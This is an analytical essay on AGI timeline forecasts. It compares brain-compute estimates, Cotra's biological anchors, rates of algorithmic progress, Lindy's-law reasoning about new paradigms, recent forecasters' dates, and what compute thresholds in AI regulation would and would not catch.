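Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to run a program as capable as a human brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could in theory perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By his central estimate, the chips needed to run such a program therefore cost about $100,000, but nobody knew how to write or train it.

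### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 draft report to forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. One answer, the "lifetime anchor", starts from what a brain computes while growing up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP.

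Cannell's figure for a human lifetime is ten times higher than Cotra's, mainly because he assumes 100 operations a second per synapse. Cotra multiplied her figure by about 1,000, because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then ruled out some very low values. These changes raised her median to about 10²⁸. Epoch AI summarizes her other anchors and the weight she gave each.

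| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all these figures are much too low.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumes a model that computes about as fast as a brain and has the number of weights typical of a network that fast. The amount of training data then depends on the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra's short horizon goes up to about 17 minutes, the medium one to 12 days and the long one to 32 years.

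The genome anchor assumes a model with as many weights as the genome has bytes, trained in a way that resembles evolution. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with brains like a tiny worm's. At about 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds would be 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight for two main reasons. For it to be right, AI designs would have to be much more efficient than she expected, and tasks would have to give useful feedback within seconds. It also implied that companies could already have trained transformative AI. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and ten times as much computation would have cost only about $10 million. Many companies could have afforded that,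 but none had produced transformative AI.

Byrnes answered both points in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). If the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from a neural network's, estimates based on neural networks don't apply to it, and no company could have used an algorithm that nobody had found. He assumed for the sake of argument that such an algorithm exists, so his reply shows that Cotra's reasons don't rule it out but gives no evidence that it exists.

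He also objected to the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's figure is already in computer operations, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty for using a machine counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the factor to be well below 1 once engineers have improved the software. For example, the brain might use 30 neurons to produce a repeating rhythm that a programmer could write as one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* objected that Cotra based the factor partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The commenter argued that these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the AI of 2020.

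### Models that have passed the lifetime figure

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These are about 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet neither model could learn an unfamiliar profession the way a person can.

The gap in computation between the brain and AI training is much smaller than the gap in data, though the brain may still have a far more efficient algorithm. The brain does much more computing for each word it takes in. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 300 billion tokens, or a little over 10¹² FLOP per word. A 20-year-old's brain has performed about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and taken in perhaps 400 million words, which is 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, over 1,000 times as much. Even if only a tenth of that goes into language, the brain uses over 100 times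 as much computation per word as GPT-3's training did.

Some of the brain's sample efficiency could therefore come from its size. Cannell thinks the brain resembles a much larger model trained on much less data, which makes sense because an animal can grow more synapses more easily than it can extend its childhood to learn from more data. Kim and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since larger models and more computation let them use about a fifth as much text. That saving is still tiny compared with the difference in how much data a teenager and an LLM learn from.

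The brain may also compute more than Carlsmith estimated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the firing of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed networks of five to eight layers to predict its firing to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from those receptors, which help a neuron's branches respond to combinations of inputs.

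In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith notes that an earlier version of this work could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A lifetime would then take 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times what xAI used to train Grok 4, so the brain would no longer look efficient.

But some network may match a neuron with less computation than any that Beniaguev and colleagues found, and thinking may not depend on every detail of when a neuron fires. 10²¹ FLOP/s also looks high on physical grounds. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and from this Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ if it multiplied numbers the way present chips do. The brain may not work by anything like these operations, so these figures aren't strict limits. Still, the single-neuron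 result is a better reason to widen the range of estimates than to replace the central one.

If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, AI models have used a tiny fraction as much computation. Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation is 200 trillion times Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that even this is too low to be an upper limit, because repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment. But evolution's role was closer to designing a model than to training it, and LLMs also inherit knowledge, since their training text records what billions of people discovered.

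Large models may also already be near the human level in a broad sense, with developers having used much of the computation to give them knowledge no single person has. A person who learns law with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't also learn medicine, programming and 50 languages. If GPT-4 had the combined knowledge of 20 specialists, it would be reasonable for its training to take 20 lifetimes of computation. This would help explain the gap in computation, but not why a model with so much knowledge has trouble learning a new job.

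### One gaming computer

Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's central figure is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 per cent chance that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He counts an AI as human-level only if it can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also allows researchers three years to improve the algorithm after it becomes widely known.

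He takes the lower figure for synapses, 10¹⁴, and allows only one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He thinks even his estimate for the brain is too high, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares a neuron simulation to an emulator, a program that imitates another machine. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's nearly perfect emulator needed a 3-gigahertz processor, 1,000 times as fast, but less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers.

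If Byrnes is right, training would also take little computation. Twenty years at his figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4.

Cannell objected that an RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies grids of mostly nonzero numbers. Most neurons in the cortex aren't connected to most of their neighbours, so a grid of their connections would be mostly zeros, and the chip would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. He estimated that a simulation would have to process 10¹⁵ grid entries 100 times a second, which is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Reading 10¹⁴ connections once a second, at one byte each, would also take 100 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, so running one brain would require 100 of the chips.

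Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need a simulated neuron for every real one. If the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, a computer could give the idea a serial number instead. He also thought an adult brain stores less than 10 gigabytes of learned information, but he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books. He kept his 75 per cent estimate. Cannell thinks such compression would make the program slower, because a compact store of knowledge takes more computation to use.

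Cannell's objection is strong if engineers have to copy the brain's circuits, but much weaker if they can rewrite its algorithm to suit their chips. Nobody can say how well the algorithm would suit the chips without knowing what it is. But even 1,000 chips would be a small cluster for a large AI company, so the disagreement is mainly about who could afford a brain-like AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection and how Cotra's forecast fared

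Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain needs is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that brains also run on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year computers could first draw that much power. He expected new methods to make the calculations irrelevant, and he also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

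Cotra's forecast may still be useful as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take to arrive. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, as Epoch AI notes, so a more efficient approach might produce transformative AI sooner. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance of it by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She expected "effective computation", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow about 3.6 times a year. It grew 10.7 times a year, which over five years is 140,000-fold growth instead of 600-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, while a later estimate was threefold a year. Her main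 source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed that progress would be slower on a harder task. With corrected figures, a later version of her model gives a date of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the neural network anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. As for Yudkowsky, the retrospective finds that no new method had overturned the calculations by early 2026. But he had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would replace it. The retrospective says this reasoning has held up.

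This assessment is favourable, but the date Cotra forecast hasn't arrived. It shows that her model tracked growth in computation well, not that any of her anchors is the right amount of computation for AGI. The correction also relies on the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which Byrnes thinks is misleading.

### How long a thousandfold gap would last

Suppose AI training is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as Cotra assumed. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the gap will close in

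log 1,000 ÷ log r years.

If the computation used in AI training triples every year, this takes 6.3 years. If it grows sixfold every year, this takes 3.9 years, and if it grows sixteenfold, 2.5 years. At any of these rates, the brain's advantage in computation would soon disappear, even if nobody learned anything more about neurons.

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell between 2012 and 2023. The rate of 16 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by MIRI, an AI safety research group. It tracked how the least computation anyone had used to reach each of a series of test scores fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores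 ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the analysis's forecast for the following year was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The higher rates measure how fast developers catch up with a level that some model has already reached. Developers can, for instance, train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Distillation won't help them match the brain at something no model can do yet, because there is no model to learn it from.

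Even the lower rate may be weak evidence about learning algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested in small experiments accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that others in the literature accounted for another factor of less than 10, which leaves a factor of at least 220. Most of the total gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, chiefly the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

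Byrnes uses their work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to show how this can mislead. Suppose transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large in a 2025 training run as in a 2018 one. If developers had only made their transformers bigger in between, the usual method would still record a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the algorithm had not changed.

Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counted some gains twice when he guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. If a company buys more chips, the share of their power it can use might fall from 60 to 40 per cent because more chips are harder to coordinate. Engineers who restore the share to 60 per cent might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but the extra chips already account for it. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training LLMs and that Amodei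 has a great deal.

Byrnes's best example is nanochat, a small LLM that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, code better suited to the chips for 2.5 and better training text for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his view could fit the facts and didn't measure them.

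Byrnes thinks the efficiency of the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and a correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training text. This is at most about 30 per cent a year, close to what Cotra assumed for efficiency as a whole. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take at least 24 years to close. Developers could close it sooner with better data, but that would not mean they had matched the brain's way of learning.

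Byrnes expects the gap to close suddenly, once someone finds the cortex's algorithm. The switch to transformers is a partial precedent, since one new architecture brought a large share of the gain. But researchers developed it through ordinary work on neural networks, and they still train transformers by backpropagation.

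## How the views lead to different forecast dates

Byrnes believes in a missing algorithm but doesn't conclude that AGI must be far off. The date depends on three quantities:

1. the chance that present methods are enough for AGI
2. the wait for a new paradigm if they are not
3. the time it takes to turn that paradigm into AGI

If p is the chance that present methods are enough, the chance of AGI by a given year is

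pA + (1 − p)B.

Here A is the chance that present methods produce AGI by that year, assuming they can do it at all. B is the chance that researchers find a new paradigm and turn it into AGI by that year, assuming present methods can't do it.

Suppose two people doubt LLMs, and both put p at 0.1 and A at 0.9 for 2035. The first thinks a new paradigm could come quickly and puts B at 0.4, so her chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.09 + 0.36, or 45 per cent. The second puts B at 0.05 and gets 13.5 per cent. A third person trusts LLMs and puts p at 0.6, but agrees with the second about everything else. He gets 56 per cent, which is 11 points from the first sceptic's forecast, while the two sceptics are 31.5 points apart.

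Cotra asked what 2020 methods could do with enough computation, so the resulting median of 2052 mostly concerns the first quantity. Cannell gave a 75 per cent chance by 2032, partly because he expected the second to be short, with better software soon following cheap hardware.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed a lot in 2026, although he still thinks AI lacks an important human ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI in "the next decade or two", and defined it as AI that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He expected a wait mainly because AI could not yet learn continually as humans do. He thought companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but might need another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

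Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argued that other laboratories prepare their slides differently and that the biologist's next task will be different too. He said that building a training program for each small part of a job is impractical, whereas a person just learns each part. He also found it very implausible that automated researchers would invent human-like learning when they lacked the learning abilities of a child.

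In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this was most of a decade away. He still thinks models learn badly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. His forecast changed because he now expects models that learn badly on the job to become good enough at AI research to fix that.

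Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can score many of its results. Automated researchers could measure how well a model predicts unseen text, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is producing training data and finding measures that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel replied that machine learning researchers already do much of the data work without expertise in other fields. He and a Princeton student compared training texts and architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better text explained more of the progress in text prediction than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in the text came from filtering it and generating artificial examples.

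This makes it more likely that AI can speed up its own development, but it also fits Byrnes's claim that the core learning algorithm has improved little. Automated researchers could become excellent at filtering text without discovering a new way to learn. A score for learning unfamiliar games would be more useful in the search for a new learning algorithm, provided that early versions of it scored well enough for anyone to notice.

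Other people who think continual learning is missing have given a wide range of dates. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He listed continual learning among several problems he thought researchers could solve, though not quickly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also lists it among the things still missing, along with better memory and more consistent reasoning. In December 2025 he said AGI was 5 to 10 years away, but he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments' attention, which is a reason for caution about his date.

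LeCun wants to replace LLMs, which is a bigger change than Karpathy expects. But in October 2024 LeCun said it would take years, if not a decade, to get his own design fully working. So a person can reject LLMs as a route to AGI and still expect human-level AI in the 2030s.

### Forecasts based on automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, relies more than anyone else here on AI speeding up research. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. A reply under Patel's December post explains how the scenario deals with continual learning. Companies at first just update their models more often, until automated research becomes fast enough to find a more human-like method. If that method were 10 years of ordinary research away, a fivefold speedup would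 cut the wait to two years.

The group's dates have moved in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. At the lower pace, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the forecasts had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

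METR, an organization that tests AI models, then spent about three months studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

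Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

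The group's forecasts for an automated researcher differ by more than a year, depending on the method. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, gives February 2027.

The agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods assume that recent trends at AI companies will continue. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its LLMs, which is highly relevant if LLMs can become AGI. But if AGI needs a different learning algorithm, what matters is how fast researchers are progressing towards it, and nobody has measured that. Even with a constant 1.7-fold speedup, research that would otherwise take 10 years would take almost six.

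Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the trends themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He checks forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data on its actual use inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than the tests, so AI may need human help with it for longer than the forecasts imply.

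Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that the METR report points to earlier dates but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

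### Why the panel's date is so late

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey in April and May. The experts' median estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 per cent. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

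The date is late partly because the definition requires the AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model that could run most offices but not teach a class would not meet this definition. The panel also answered several months before the METR report.

The recent record of such forecasters counts against them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts were mostly about how fast existing methods would improve, so a person who underestimated LLMs could still be right that AGI needs something else.

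| Forecaster | Stated | Forecast | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2025 | Probably 5–25 years | A new paradigm that leads to superintelligence |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About 10 years | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as a person |
| Patel | December 2025 | 10–20 years | AI that automates 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 | AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job |
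| Hassabis | 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Human-level AI |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65 per cent before 2028 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | AI as good as the best experts in every field |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Median 2040 | Full automation |

### How long until the next paradigm?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate the second quantity using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

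The law follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in a paradigm's lifetime. A successor will arrive within t years only if the T years so far make up at least T ÷ (T + t) of that lifetime. The chance of this is

1 − T ÷ (T + t) = t ÷ (T + t).

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally important advance within three years is therefore 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25 per cent, and within nine years it is 50 per cent. Alexander concluded that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the chance that it will arrive around 2030.

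The forecast depends heavily on which discovery we count from. Alexander also tried counting from modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The same formula can also be applied to backpropagation, counting from the 1986 paper, and to the first neural networks, counting from Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958.

| Clock starts with | Years by 2026 | Chance of a successor within 3 years | 25 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
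|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 2029 | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 2031 | 2042 |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 40 | 7% | 2039 | 2066 |
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 | 4% | 2049 | 2094 |

Alexander has a good reason not to start in 1958. The brain is a neural network, so someone who wants AI to be more like the brain has little reason to expect a future without neural networks. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the LLM, which makes 2017 a reasonable start for him. Byrnes wants a learning algorithm that AI doesn't have, and developers still rely on backpropagation, so 1986 suits his view better. If the count starts in 1986, the law implies that in 2025 there was only about a 28 per cent chance of a wait between 5 and 25 years, and a 61 per cent chance of a longer one. His forecast therefore needs a reason to expect faster progress than the law predicts.

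Backpropagation's successor may arrive sooner than Lindy's law suggests, because far more people work on AI now than in 1986. If the amount of AI research doubles every five years, researchers will do as much work in the next five years as in the previous 40. Applying Lindy's law to work instead of years then reduces the median wait from 40 years to five. Alexander argues that this kind of growth usually makes up for the easiest discoveries running out, so he treats his estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

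But most of the new researchers are improving LLMs. Alexander himself says companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs still get better with more computation. That could delay the search for years if LLMs keep improving but never become AGI. Once progress stops, he expects companies to try the many proposals they already know about and to find one that works within months. This assumes that a suitable proposal exists by then, and Byrnes thinks nobody has one yet.

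The formula also estimates when something as important as the transformer will arrive, which may not be enough for AGI. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the next such paradigm is enough, Alexander's estimate of 25 per cent within three years falls to 12.5 per cent. The estimate is good evidence against ignoring AGI for decades because "we need a new paradigm", but it is too sensitive to its starting point to show when AGI will come.

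A result in mathematics may hint at whether AI can shorten the wait for a new learning algorithm. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of Byrnes's examples of a problem that might resist a huge effort. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if mathematicians confirm the result, a learning algorithm could be harder to find, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly before proving it, while nobody can write down in advance exactly what the algorithm has to do.

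### A late start and a sudden finish

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is almost entirely a guess about the second quantity. He thinks the first is close to zero, since he doesn't expect LLMs ever to become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he can't rule out 2030, because LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though that required building data centres and training many experts. A new paradigm could use the data centres and experts that already exist. Given the current state of the research, he doubts that it will take less than five years. He left the range unchanged when he added a note to the essay in July 2026.

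Byrnes expects the last stage, from the new paradigm's first impressive result to superintelligence, to take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of ten could do 30 person-years in three years. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes that the same stage takes millions of person-years. A company would need the equivalent of a million researchers to do a million person-years of research in one year, so the scenario depends on AI doing most of the research. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on that, and he thinks AI that improves itself would only shorten an already brief period.

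He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain the difference:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ resistance.

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving an AI system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance." In *AI 2027*, improvement becomes harder, but automated researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the resistance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a small team would be enough to improve it.

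He mainly argues that progress would be slow only if something let the new AI do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. Engineers could easily make a brain-like program larger, run it faster or copy it, so he doesn't see what could hold it back. Greenblatt answers that early versions would use computation inefficiently, and companies might run short of chips before researchers could fix this.

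Training could also cause a delay, since a human brain needs many years to mature. Byrnes expects a program to need perhaps two weeks, because it can run faster than a brain and learn from many experiences at once. Eighteen years of learning would take about nine weeks at 100 times human speed, and two weeks at about 500 times. He thinks the same training run might take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week. In that case, nobody would have time to sell or widely test a weaker version. He says a company with a big lead and excellent secrecy could choose to go more slowly, but he expects this to add months at most.

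The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest part of his forecast. He presents it as a guess, and it can't be compared with a precedent because no previous AI method has gone from its first impressive result to superintelligence. AlphaZero passed the human level quickly, but only at games. His argument about obstacles is stronger, though it mostly shows that he can't think of one, and engineers often discover the obstacles to a technology only when they try to build it.

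### Regulating large data centres

If Byrnes is right about hardware, laws aimed at the largest training runs will miss the most dangerous AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. Byrnes estimates that training brain-like AI would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each running at its full speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could do the training in 23 days.

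Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where the large data centres are and what runs in them. He worries about research in which people experiment with small models and publish the results, which he considers almost impossible to regulate. He recalls that an encryption algorithm spread even though the United States restricted its export, and that a court found the restrictions unconstitutional.

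He thinks campaigns against LLMs could even make matters worse, because researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present their work as the safer alternative. He thinks most of them sincerely believe this. He does see some value in modest measures, such as telling AI companies that they may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

If Greenblatt is right, however, the same thresholds could let regulators see the first powerful system, though they might have only a year or so before smaller groups could copy it. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If that system needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, training it will take 10²⁷ FLOP by Cotra's lifetime figure, which is above both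 thresholds. With Byrnes's lower estimate of the brain's computation, it would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the European threshold.

Large data centres would also matter if Patel is right that AI will do the research. Thousands of automated researchers would need many chips, even if the algorithm they discover can run on a single chip. Limits on data centres could therefore delay a new paradigm, though they would do little to stop a small group of people from finding it on their own.

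Governments could lower the thresholds, but a limit of 2 × 10²² FLOP would be less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It would cover many companies and university groups, most of them working on harmless projects. Governments would also have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

The alternative is to restrict the algorithms themselves. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A few companies could agree to this, and inspectors could partly verify compliance. A pause would work much less well in Byrnes's scenario, where the crucial idea may come from someone outside those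 companies who has already published it.
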